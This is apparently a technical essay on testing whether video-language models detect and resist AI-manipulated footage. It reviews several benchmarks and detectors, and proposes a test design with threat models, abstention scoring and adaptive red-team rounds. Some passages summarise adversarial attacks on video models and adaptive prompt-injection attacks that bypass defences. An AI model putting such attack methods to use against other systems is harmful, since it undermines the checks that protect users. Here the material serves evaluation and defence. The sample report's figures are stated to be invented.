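AI tools can make a video show events that never happened, whereas rain and black frames hide part of what the camera recorded. *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes TikTok videos in which police officers appear to kiss and grope people under arrest. The arrests were real, and the footage seems to come from reality television. TikTok users altered part of it with AI and put that part before a longer stretch of unaltered footage, apparently to keep people watching.

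The signs that MVTamperBench lists in its prompt, such as blackouts and rotated frames, wouldn't help a model here. The altered opening joins the real arrest at a cut, but cuts are common in television. A model would have to notice a fault in the picture, such as a hand that merges with a sleeve, a difference in faces or clothes between the two parts, or that nobody in the rest of the video reacts to what the officer did. If the alteration left no such clue, only the original broadcast could prove that the video had been changed. Some of the videos carry a note about the use of AI, and a model that reads the note could answer correctly without detecting the alteration itself.

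Other clips contain no genuine footage. *Videos Of NYPD Officers Arresting ICE Agents Are NOT Real* (Duke, 2025) identifies a series of police confrontations as generated by Sora, OpenAI's video generator. *Videos of woman in niqab telling police ‘you can’t arrest me’*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a generated clip in which an officer's hat vanishes after about four seconds. A model that samples one frame per second would receive frames from before and after the hat vanishes, but it would have to compare them and recognise the missing hat as a fault.

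At the other extreme, an edit can be tiny. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites the verification expert Henk van Ess, who describes "hybrid AI" images that are authentic except for one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform.

These cases don't show how common each kind of manipulation is. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports forensics expert Hany Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake, but that figure doesn't separate edited from generated material. A one-second blackout or rotation is a poor stand-in for manipulations like these, because any viewer can see the edit and it adds no false event. MVTamperBench's cuts and substitutions are closer to what people do with real footage.

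### Recognising, locating and resisting

Suppose someone uses AI to turn the woman's red coat green in the corridor clip. A tester could check whether a model detects AI-made material in the clip, and whether it locates the change to the coat between 0:08 and 0:09. The tester could also check whether the edit distorts the model's answers to questions. The model should still answer that the woman leaves first, but it shouldn't present the green coat as a fact about what happened.

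Five recent studies cover parts of this topic. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses ASMR videos, which feature close-up sounds such as tapping and cutting. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed Sora clips to chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RA-Bench, which starts from footage of wars, disasters and other crises. *AVFakeBench* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes small local edits. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVID-Bench, in which models search the web to work out what is false in a video.

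| Test | Skill | Best commercial model | People | False alarms on real footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoASMR-Bench | Recognising | Gemini 3 Pro, 70.6% accuracy | 87.5% | 3–11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (calculated) |
| NewsGuard | Recognising | Gemini, 22.5% of replies right without a watermark | Not tested | No real clips |
| RA-Bench | Recognising | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63.4% balanced accuracy | About 66% (calculated) | About 28% for Gemini (calculated), 23% for people |
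| AVFakeBench | Recognising, and partly locating | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.1% accuracy | Not tested | 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when naming the type of forgery |
| EVID-Bench | Explaining what is false, with web search | GPT-5.5, 61.4% of false points found | 57.5% on a subset | 5–17% for three models |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of generated clips that a model recognises as generated and the share of real clips that it accepts as real. The rows use different measures and different material, so their scores aren't comparable.

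### Recognising generated footage

For VideoASMR-Bench, Wang, Wu and colleagues collected 1,500 real clips from popular YouTube videos and generated imitations with nine video generators. The main comparison covers four generators, with equal numbers of real and generated clips. Models received eight frames per clip, with sound if they could process it. Ten people also judged a sample of the clips, and they saw more of the motion than the models did.

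The paper's introduction highlights that models recognised only 12.5% of the clips from Google's Veo 3.1 generator. That figure is an average for four older models and excludes Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested. Gemini 3 Pro was 77.9% accurate in the Veo 3.1 test. On a balanced set, that accuracy requires recognising at least 56% of the generated clips. People were 81.3% accurate in the same test, so the best model was only slightly behind them on the most realistic clips.

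The F1 scores are less useful because three of the four for Gemini 3 Pro are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, probably by mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own figures are consistent, and under the formula used earlier for reversed clips, they imply that it mostly erred by accepting fakes. It recognised 15% to 42% of generated clips, depending on the generator, and flagged 3% to 11% of real ones.

Much of models' apparent skill at recognising Sora videos as AI-generated comes from the moving logo Sora puts on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 95.8% of Sora clips with the logo and 25.0% after Wang, Wu and colleagues removed it. Including sound raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's recognition of Veo clips from 17% to 25%. Test results can therefore depend on whether the clips keep their logo and sound.

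Chomnalez and Marchl found the same dependence on the logo with 20 Sora videos that promoted false news claims. They asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Without the logo, Grok failed on 95% of the 40 prompts, ChatGPT on 92.5% and Gemini on 77.5%. With the logo, Grok failed on 30%, ChatGPT on 7.5% and Gemini on none. The Decoder, a technology news site, presumes the versions were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

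The NewsGuard test included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have passed every time. Its 40 prompts covered only 20 videos. The test also counted refusals as failures, although leaving the user without an answer does less harm than confirming a false story.

Such shortcuts are less useful on RA-Bench. Liang, Ma and colleagues took 1,830 real clips and gave the first frame and a description of each to nine generators, which produced 16,056 continuations. Each generated clip starts from the same scene as a real one. They removed the sound and saved all clips with the same video codec, so a model can't get the answer from the codec, as it may have done from the file conversion in MVTamperBench. Resolution and frame rate still differ between generators.

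Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten general models, but its balanced accuracy ranged from 74.5% on the open generator LTX to 54.3% on ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. GPT-5.5 accepted over 99% of real clips but recognised at most 4.4% of generated ones. When it had to score each clip from 0 to 100 instead, it ranked a generated clip above a real one about 62% of the time. It could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, even though it labelled almost every clip "real".

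The tests ran in June and July 2026, and newer models may do better. RA-Bench also reached the commercial models through developer interfaces and gave them 16 small frames per clip. Google objected to a related test of chatbots by Full Fact, saying that a developer channel "isn't representative of how most people use AI". That objection partly applies to RA-Bench, but not to NewsGuard, whose analysts uploaded videos directly to the chatbots.

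People were not much better than Gemini on RA-Bench. Twenty reviewers labelled generated clips correctly in 60.3% of judgements and real ones in 71.9%. They caught 75.8% of the clips from one open generator but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. Gemini also did worse on clips that deceived people. It recognised 34.3% of 633 generated clips that five reviewers all labelled real, compared with 49.9% of clips from a similar mix of generators in the full set.

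Other studies also found that human accuracy depends on the material. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) tested 87 people, who correctly identified 64% of real clips, 43% of clips generated from text and 49% of outpainted clips, in which AI extends a picture beyond its original edges. In *DF26* (2026), people labelled 52.6% of fake videos correctly, compared with 70% to 75% in two related datasets, while their accuracy on real videos hardly differed. The 87.5% for ASMR clips is therefore a poor guide to how well people would judge a generated news video.

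### Finding the altered part

AVFakeBench has 3,000 clips, of which 1,000 are real, 950 have edited picture or sound, and 1,050 have generated picture or sound. In one local edit, software removes a small boat from the water between the third and fifth seconds. Since two thirds of the clips are forgeries, a model that always answers "fake" would have 66.7% accuracy. None of the 11 models did better, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 60.1%, is more useful than a constant answer because it doesn't label every real clip fake.

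Xia and colleagues then asked models to choose among seven combinations of real, edited and generated picture and sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly for 74.8% of real clips, 15.2% of generated ones and 6.8% of edited ones. Random guessing would give 14.3%. A model gets no credit if it notices a change in the picture but wrongly reports a change in the sound, so Gemini may have noticed edits in some of the clips it got wrong.

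In the task closest to locating an edit, models chose the main evidence from five written descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 43.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. A model could choose a plausible description without finding the fault in the picture, and running the test without the videos would show how often that happens. *Beyond Static Artifacts* (2026) sets a more direct task for deepfakes. It asks which region was altered and when, and lets models answer that the video is authentic.

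EVID-Bench asks for an explanation in the model's own words. It contains 222 videos, each with three to five false points that a model should identify. Professional editors made 150 of them by cutting, reordering or combining real footage. In the other 72, a face was swapped, an AI segment was inserted, or AI added, removed or replaced an object. Models could search online for related videos and compare them with the one they were given.

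GPT-5.5 found 79% of the false points in the conventionally edited videos but only 14% in those altered with AI. The arrest videos most resemble the videos with inserted segments, in which it found 17% of the false points. Models often detected the extra material in these videos but misidentified it as footage from another real recording. A model that made the same error with an arrest video would misidentify a fabricated assault as a real one from a different arrest.

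The low scores partly reflect how Yu and colleagues chose the videos. They kept an AI-altered video only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed to identify the manipulation visually, so the claim that leading models can't detect these videos visually follows from the selection and doesn't extend to AI edits in general. But web search didn't make up for the models' failure to detect the edits visually, even though they often found the related videos.

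To measure false alarms, Yu and colleagues also used 60 authentic videos on similar topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 16.7% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each flagged 5%. Ordinary cuts in reviews and videos of daily life seem to have caused some of these errors. Three researchers with editing experience found 57.5% of the false points in a 54-video subset, so people also find it hard to explain a good fake.

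### Answers that follow the false story

None of the five studies measures resistance to manipulation by asking ordinary questions about a video before and after an AI edit. Some indirect evidence suggests that models are misled. When Chomnalez and Marchl showed ChatGPT and Gemini a Sora video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, both replied that news sources supported the story. This is worse than failing to detect a fake, because a user would take the reply as independent confirmation.

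For EVID-Bench, Yu and colleagues kept a conventionally edited video only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both described it as the editor intended. All 150 of these videos therefore misled both models, but without the number of rejected videos, nobody can calculate how often such edits mislead them.

A model may answer "AI-generated" when asked whether footage is authentic but still describe the fabricated events as fact when asked for a summary, so a high recognition score doesn't show that it will handle such footage correctly in other tasks.

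### Detectors, watermarks and provenance records

OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. One could conclude that general models shouldn't have to judge authenticity, since dedicated detectors exist. These detectors can examine fine pixel patterns that a video-language model loses when it shrinks and compresses frames. Some also locate edits. *VICA* (2026), for example, predicts what each region should contain from its surroundings and compares the prediction with the actual picture.

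There is good evidence that dedicated detectors work on some generated footage. *A Generalizable and Explainable Framework for Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 99.3% on three generators absent from the detector's training data. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random generated clip as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. But the test covered only Sora, Pika and VideoCrafter-2, and the real clips came from a different collection than the generated ones, so differences in how the two collections were processed may have raised the score.

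Detectors do much worse on video from newer generators. On public tests, seven dedicated detectors had AUCs between 67.6% and 98.6%. On RA-Bench, their average AUC was between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. At a threshold that falsely flags 5% of real clips, they would catch an average of only 2.8% to 7.5% of generated ones, about the same as guessing. The best detector also changed from one generator to another, so choosing the top scorer on a public test would not solve the problem.

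Liang, Ma and colleagues also tested language models trained specifically to detect generated video. Two versions of one system, Skyra, had a balanced accuracy of about 69%. When the team replaced the timestamps in the prompt with frame numbers but kept the same frames, their accuracy fell to about 55%. In Skyra's training data, whether a clip ended at exactly five seconds correlated with its correct label, so the system had probably learned to use clip length to classify videos.

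Sharing a video online can remove even more evidence. Liang, Ma and colleagues recompressed clips, halved their width and height, lowered the frame rate and added a news badge. The specially trained models then recognised only 1.4% of generated clips, down from 46.0%. Adding just the badge to recompressed clips cut recognition from 29.9% to 14.0%, although the badge changed nothing in the scene.

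A watermark avoids the need to look for accidental traces. Google's SynthID adds an invisible mark designed to survive changes such as cropping. Finding the mark is strong evidence that a Google tool produced or altered the content, but its absence shows very little because other companies' generators don't add it. When NewsGuard asked why Gemini had missed the Sora videos, Google replied that it had announced verification only for content from its own AI.

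Visible marks are easier to lose. NewsGuard removed Sora's logo with a free online tool, and Duke found that many of the fake police videos had carried the Sora label before other users copied them across platforms. Someone could also paste a logo onto a real recording to discredit it.

A provenance record describes where a file came from and what software did to it. Content Credentials, the best-known standard, attaches a digital signature that makes later changes to the file detectable. A valid record can support the footage's claimed origin, but it can't prove that the scene wasn't staged. Many cameras don't create a record, and uploading a file can remove it, so its absence doesn't count against the footage.

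| Tool | What a positive result supports | What no result supports | Real footage in a false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated detector | The clip resembles generated material the detector can recognise | Little, especially for new generators or compressed files | Can't expose it |
| Watermark | A tool that adds this mark produced or altered the content | Nothing about other tools or removed marks | Can't expose it |
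| Signed provenance record | The file matches its signed history | Nothing about whether the footage is real | Can help if the record gives a time or place |
| General model with web search | A related video contradicts the clip | The search may have missed the source | Can help if it finds the source |

The objection is partly right about recognising and locating AI-made material, because a general model shouldn't guess from a few small frames when it could check a watermark or provenance record. But if those checks are inconclusive, it should tell the user. In NewsGuard's tests, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok rarely disclosed that they couldn't detect AI content, doing so in only 2.5%, 10% and 13% of cases respectively.

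Other tools can't replace the model for answering questions, though. A user who asks for a summary of an arrest video may never run a detector, and a detector's warning wouldn't show which parts of the scene the model can still use. Van Ess similarly argues that human investigators will probably fail if they rely only on a detector or only on traditional checking.

The general model's advantage is clearest when a video uses authentic footage to tell a false story. In the EVID-Bench videos that place real events in the wrong time, place or context, GPT-5.5 found 88.5% of the false points by searching for related footage. A detector could correctly report that nothing in those videos was AI-generated, and the viewer would still be misled about what happened.

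## How to test resilience to manipulated footage

None of the tests described so far could support a general claim that a model is resilient to manipulated footage. MVTamperBench measures whether models detect edits, but not whether they still answer questions correctly after the edits. Trust-videoLLMs tests models' answers after frames are dropped or shuffled, but it uses too few questions to distinguish most models from one another. A tester can combine the useful parts of these designs in one procedure, as the corridor clip shows.

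### The claim and the manipulator

Nobody can test the statement "this model is robust", because no result would contradict it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues make this point about systems meant to withstand deliberately misleading inputs in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They ask for a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without limits on what the attacker can do, an attacker could replace the whole video.

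A testable claim for the corridor camera might be: "On 20-second recordings from a fixed indoor camera, editing one second lowers the model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points if the correct answer stays the same. If the edit changes the correct answer, the model gives the new answer at least 75% of the time, or abstains that often if the question no longer has an answer." Both thresholds are invented, and a company whose staff check every recording could accept weaker ones. The tester should set them before seeing any results.

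The manipulator in this case wants to hide who left first, and has the saved file and ordinary editing software but can't change the camera or the model. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that an attacker knows how the system works, so the tester should assume the manipulator knows which model reviews the footage and how often it samples frames. The tester also has to state how much effort the manipulator can make, because someone who can try 50 versions on the model and keep the one that works is a stronger opponent than someone with a single attempt.

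### Choosing edits and deriving the answers

Edits differ in type, length, place and severity. Seven types, three lengths, three places and two severities give 126 versions of each clip, or 126,000 for 1,000 clips. Instead of testing them all, a tester can draw a few versions of each clip at random and use the same ones for every model.

Testers can estimate the effect of accidental damage by editing random places in a video. Edits to the decisive second come closer to what a manipulator would do, so the two sets need separate scores. The results also need a breakdown by type of edit, because a model's resistance to one type is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. In the rankings by Wang and colleagues, MiniCPM-V-2.6 comes first of 23 models for resistance to computed pixel changes but 22nd for dropped and shuffled frames. ShareGPT4Video comes last for pixel changes but second for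 dropped and shuffled frames.

After an edit changes a clip's content, someone has to work out the correct answer again from the edited clip. *VirtueBench* offers a model for this work, although its clips lose evidence through sparse frame sampling rather than tampering. One annotator answered each question from the sampled frames and recorded when the evidence appeared, and another checked the result. A tester could also use the recorded times to identify which edits affect the evidence. The annotators could see both the answer for the full video and a reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have drawn them towards those answers, so at least one annotator in a manipulation test should work from the edited clip alone.

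### Controls

Every edited file has passed through editing software, so the tester needs a control, which is an unedited copy saved with the same software and settings. MVTamperBench lacks this control.

The test should also include ordinary edits, such as a scene cut, a caption or a labelled replay. Because tampering here means any deliberate alteration, a warning about one of these edits isn't a false alarm. But it may be useless to someone looking for concealment, so these warnings should be reported in a separate row.

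Other controls check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on an earlier method that included one condition known to have no effect and others known to have an effect. In a video test, running the same clip twice can serve as the first kind of condition. An entirely black clip can serve as the second, because the only correct response is to abstain. If a model still names the right person more often than chance, the question must reveal the answer.

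### What to record

For each clip, the tester records the model's answer, any warning about the footage, any abstention, and the log of delivered frames. A wrong answer with no warning is the most dangerous combination for the user. *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (2026) reports that leading video models can lose 15 to 30 points of accuracy under blur, glare or occlusion without detecting that their evidence is poor. Accuracy alone would show this drop but not whether the model warned the user.

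The tester should ask about the event and about tampering in separate sessions, because a question about tampering may change how the model answers questions about the event. The tester should also count unprompted warnings separately, because most users won't ask about tampering.

People should answer the same questions about the same files as the models. Each person should see only one version of a clip, so nobody can remember the answer from the original. If people also miss an edit, the footage may contain no sign of it. Sethuraman and colleagues give both chance levels and human scores for this reason, and most of their models fell below chance on tasks where people scored 78% to 100%.

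Finally, testers should hide some types of edit from developers until the test. Carlini and colleagues warn that a system can overfit to the attacks used in its training, so testing on those attacks probably overstates its resilience. New clips with the same types of edit would not reveal this overfitting.

### Scoring abstention

VirtueBench, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, gives a point for a refusal whenever the supplied frames don't contain the answer. This addresses the problem of scoring that rewards a guess over a truthful refusal.

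The benchmark has 1,328 questions about 901 videos from six older benchmarks. Its makers sampled each video at up to five levels, from 64 to 1,024 frames, and set the correct answer separately for each level. They replaced the multiple-choice options with free answers and removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from one frame or from common sense. GPT-4o then checked whether the model had declined to answer and, if it hadn't, whether its answer matched the correct one.

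The judging rules give no credit for a correct answer that the frames don't support. For example, one question is about the Gucci family tree, and 64 frames don't show enough of it to answer. GPT-5 still gave the right number of grandsons, probably from general knowledge, and got no point. Tests on manipulated footage should use the same rule, because a model should report what the footage supports.

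The table shows results at 64 frames. The last row is calculated from the published scores, which imply that 510 of the 1,328 questions were unanswerable at this level.

| Model | Answerable questions right (%) | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 71.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0 | 60.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8 | 33.5 | 50.3 |
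| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.1 | 80.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.5 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 44.7 | 0.6 | 27.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 38.0 | 0.4 | 23.6 |
| Always declines | 0 | 100 | 38.4 |

A model that declined every question would score higher overall than 14 of the 25 models tested on VirtueBench. The overall score therefore has the same weakness as F1 in MVTamperBench, where a constant answer also does well. Qwen2.5-VL-72B declined the most unanswerable questions, yet it answered fewer of the answerable ones than the much smaller LLaVA-Video-7B. It may have declined many answerable questions too, but VirtueBench doesn't report how often models did so. A tampering test should report how often models decline both unanswerable and answerable questions.

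The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. The *VirtueBench* supplement compares six small models at 64 frames. InternVideo2.5-8B came first on the multiple-choice version of MLVU, an older test of long videos, with 75.8%, but last on VirtueBench with 22.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from last on MLVU with 56.5% to second on VirtueBench with 38.0%. The supplement treats this as a correction of misleading scores, which is partly right, but a model that always declined to answer would score slightly higher than 38.0%.

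Most models' overall scores fell at the highest frame counts, which VirtueBench attributes to the difficulty of long inputs. But the share of unanswerable questions also fell, from 38% at 64 frames to 15% at 1,024. Over the same range, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score dropped from 49.3% to 31.5%. If the model had kept its 64-frame accuracy on each kind of question, the new mix alone would have lowered its score to 37.5%, which accounts for about two thirds of the drop.

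The prompt also affects the results. VirtueBench tells models not to guess. Without that instruction, refusal accuracy fell by nearly half for most of the models that had refused well with it. A tester should therefore run the test with and without the instruction, and use the results without it to estimate what ordinary users will get.

A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing unattractive without rewarding constant refusal. Suppose that, on answerable questions, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model that is right with probability p can expect

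p − λ(1 − p)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty, it always pays to guess. With λ = 1, the model should be more than 50% sure, and with λ = 3, more than 75%. In a dim clip where the model can tell only that one of two people left first, a guess is worth 0.5 points with no penalty, nothing with λ = 1 and −1 with λ = 3.

The right penalty depends on how much a mistake harms the user, so the report should also give the plain counts. If the model supplies a confidence score, the tester can vary the threshold below which the model abstains and plot the results. Carlini and colleagues recommend such a curve for any system that can reject inputs, because a system that rejects more attacks may also reject more ordinary inputs.

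### When tampering is rare

Test sets often contain as many altered clips as clean ones, while a real archive may contain hardly any. Let π be the share of videos that someone has altered, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The share of warnings that are correct is then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one video in 1,000 is altered, and a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 videos, it catches 90 of the 100 altered ones and also flags 4,995 clean ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 warnings, or about 1.8%, are correct.

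| Share of videos altered | Correct warnings with 5% false alarms (%) | Correct warnings with 0.1% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7 | 99.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 66.7 | 99.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 90.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 | 47.4 |

If one video in 1,000 is altered, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its warnings to be correct. When a tester sees no false alarms in n clean clips, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. The tester would therefore need roughly 3,300 clean clips without a false alarm to show that the rate is low enough, and 200 would be far too few.

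A detector with low precision can still be useful. If staff can check a flagged clip in ten seconds, they can review 5,085 warnings in about 14 hours, which may be worthwhile after a serious theft. But accusing someone based on a single warning would be indefensible.

### How many pairs of clips

Testing each question on both versions of a clip also makes the results more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question when evaluators compare two models, and the same method works for two versions of a video. If q is the share of questions on which exactly one version gets a right answer, D the accuracy drop and N the number of pairs, the standard error of the drop is:

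√((q − D²)/N)

With q = 10% and a drop of three points, the standard error is about 2.2 points for 200 pairs and 1.0 for 1,000. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points in the smaller test and from just over 1 to just under 5 in the larger one. The larger test would narrowly support the claim that the model loses no more than five points, but the smaller one would not.

If the tester used different clips for the clean and edited versions, with accuracies of 65% and 62%, the standard error for 1,000 clips of each would be 2.2 points. Pairing halves the standard error in this example. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller, particularly if evaluators also average over repeated answers.

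These figures assume that the pairs are independent. A model that misses one question about a dim clip may miss the others too, so five questions about that clip provide less information than five about separate clips. If m questions share each clip and their results have an average correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 200 clips with five questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The standard error rises from 1.0 to about 1.5 points, and the 1,000 pairs provide only as much information as about 455 independent pairs.

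*evalci* (2026) cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple once evaluators account for repeated sampling of the same item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles related items by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. In a video test, the tester would resample clips together with all their edits and questions.

### A manipulator who adapts

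A fixed set of edits tests a model on changes chosen in advance. A manipulator can study the model's replies and choose the edit that works best, so a good score on the fixed set overestimates how well the model would perform against such a person. Carlini and colleagues say that testing only against attacks that don't adapt is "of very limited utility".

Fixed tests can overstate how well a defence holds up against an attacker who adapts to it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that later adaptive tests bypassed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern in text agents exposed to hidden instructions, where some defences that looked strong on fixed tests failed up to 50% of the time once the attacker adapted.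 Neither result concerns video, but an attacker can adapt in the same way to any model whose replies they can observe.

For video, the closest evidence comes from *VMDT*, a broad test of trustworthiness by Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025). They altered videos with pixel changes too small for people to notice, designed to mislead three open models. These models then answered 85% to 94% of questions wrongly, apparently out of only those they had first answered correctly. Potter and colleagues kept 1,523 pairs of clean and altered videos from successful attacks and showed them to 19 other models, whose average accuracy fell by only 2.2 points.

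The results from the three targeted models suggest that the changes were largely specific to those models, as Potter and colleagues also say. A tester who used only this fixed set might miss this and conclude that the 19 models resist such changes. Nobody in this study adapted the changes to the 19 models, so the 2.2 points are weak evidence of what would happen if someone did. However, the method required full access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for commercial systems, and newer models might be harder to mislead even with access.

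The average also hides weaknesses in particular models and tasks. InternVL2.5-2B lost 18.1 points on counting, while the largest model in its family lost 0.4 points overall. Larger models tended to lose less than smaller ones in the same family, although Amazon's Nova Pro lost slightly more than the smaller Nova Lite.

Someone can hide an event in the corridor clip without access to a model, just by choosing which second to edit. To reflect that choice, a tester can count an answer as retained only if it stays the same after every content-preserving edit to the clip. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each item by its worst result instead of using the worst type of attack overall.

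The share of correct answers a model retains can be much lower under the worst edit for each clip than on average across edits. Suppose a model retains 90% of its correct answers under each of five edits. It also retains 90% under the worst edit for each clip if the same clips fail every time, but only 50% if no clip fails under more than one edit.

This stricter score also counts random errors. A model that gets a random 5% of its otherwise correct answers wrong on each run would miss about 23% of them at least once in five runs, even on unedited footage. The tester should therefore run the model on the unedited footage the same number of times and compare the two error rates.

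A separate team should then try to defeat the model within the stated limits, and report how its success grows with the number of attempts. Even if the team finds no damaging edit, one may still exist. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a determined attacker might find it directly.

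It is hard to set a limit on how noticeable a realistic edit may be. Potter and colleagues could cap the change to each pixel at 8 brightness levels, but no comparable number describes how noticeable a cut or a replaced coat is. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, argues that the problems in this newer research are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones with small pixel changes. A human trial can at least show how often people notice each edit.

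### A sample report

All the figures in this sample are invented. The test uses 1,000 recordings like the corridor clip, in which two people leave a room one after the other. The question is who leaves first, and the options include "the footage doesn't show". The model receives one frame per second. Human scores come from 200 of the recordings.

| Version shown | Correct answer | Model right (%) | Correct answers kept (%) | Model reports alteration (%) | Model abstains (%) | People right (%) |
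|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First person | 86.0 | – | 2.0 | 3.0 | 98 |
| Untouched copy, saved again | First person | 85.6 | 98.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 98 |
| Labelled replay added at the end | First person | 84.5 | 96.0 | 31.0 | 3.5 | 98 |
| Empty second blacked out | First person | 84.0 | 94.8 | 71.0 | 5.0 | 98 |
| Empty second cut out | First person | 85.5 | 97.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 98 |
| First person's second repeated | First person | 80.0 | 89.5 | 22.0 | 4.0 | 97 |
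| First person's second cut out | Other person | 79.0 | – | 4.0 | 4.0 | 97 |
| The two people's seconds swapped | Other person | 85.5 | – | 4.0 | 3.0 | 98 |
| First person's second blacked out | None | 41.0 | – | 74.0 | 41.0 | 93 |

Under the first part of the claim, the score may drop by up to five points when the correct answer stays the same. Blacking out an empty second of footage lowers the score by 2.0 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.6), and cutting one out lowers it by 0.5, so the claim holds for both. Repeating the first person's one-second segment lowers it by 6.0 points (interval 3.9 to 8.1). The results therefore don't support the claim for repetition, although the true drop could still be below five points.

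The second part requires the model to be right at least 75% of the time when an edit changes the correct answer. The model passes when the edit swaps the seconds of footage showing the two people or cuts out the first person. It does worst when the decisive second is blacked out, and there it clearly fails. It abstains in only 41% of these cases, while people abstain in 93%. When asked in a separate session whether the footage was altered, the model reports an alteration in 74% of these clips, so in many of them it can notice the black second and still name a person when asked the original question.

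After the swap, the model passes when it names the person who actually left second, because the test scores answers against the altered footage. It also reports an alteration hardly more often than it does in untouched copies. A company that wants to know what really happened therefore needs protection at the camera, such as signed recordings.

The false-alarm rate on untouched copies is 3.0%. If one recording in 1,000 had a blackout like the one in the last row, about 2.4% of the model's warnings would be correct. The labelled replays would add many more warnings in an archive of edited programmes, but few in recordings straight from a security camera.

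The model keeps 84.0% of its correct answers under the worst of the three content-preserving edits for each clip. It keeps 95.9% over three runs on the untouched copy, so random variation explains only a small part of the loss. In the adaptive round, a separate team has ten attempts at each of 100 clips that the model initially answered correctly, and it finds a content-preserving edit that produces a wrong answer for 31 of them. Retention is then 69%, well below the 89.5% for the worst single fixed content-preserving edit.

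A summary for buyers could include three findings that the single figure of 86% does not show: the model copes with short faults in empty stretches of corridor footage, often guesses when a fault hides the decisive moment, and loses about three in ten of its correct answers when someone keeps trying to manipulate the footage.

### Cost and training to the test

This test would take fairly little computation and viewing time. Running nine versions of 1,000 clips in two sessions each takes 18,000 requests, or about 36 million tokens at Google's default of about 100 tokens per second of video. Showing people nine versions of 200 clips takes about 15 hours of viewing at 30 seconds per clip.

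More varied footage takes much more work to label, because no simple rule supplies the new answers. Applying six edits to Video-MME would create 16,200 edit-question pairs, which would take 540 hours of labour if two people spent a minute each on every pair. Adaptive testing also requires skilled labour and many more requests. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that the computing cost of large models will discourage outside researchers from attempting adaptive testing. A claim of resilience could then stand for years because nobody had tried hard to refute it.

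Tests also lose value once developers know them. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) lists overlap between training and test data as a known cause of inflated scores. Published clips and edits can enter training data by accident. A developer could also generate thousands of one-second blackouts and train a model to report them, which would raise its score without helping it handle a clean cut. In one case, training on artificial rain and blur raised scores on artificial footage but lowered them on real clips.

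Keeping everything secret would prevent this but also make mistakes in the test harder to find. Carlini and colleagues favour publishing code, and accept secrets only if the owner can easily replace them and outsiders can't extract them through queries. A tester could follow this advice by publishing the software and a practice set, withholding the scored clips and some types of edit, and limiting how often each developer can submit a model. After each round, the tester would publish the used clips and record new ones. If a model scored much higher on the practice set than on the withheld edits, and people found the two sets equally hard, that would suggest the developer had trained it to the test.

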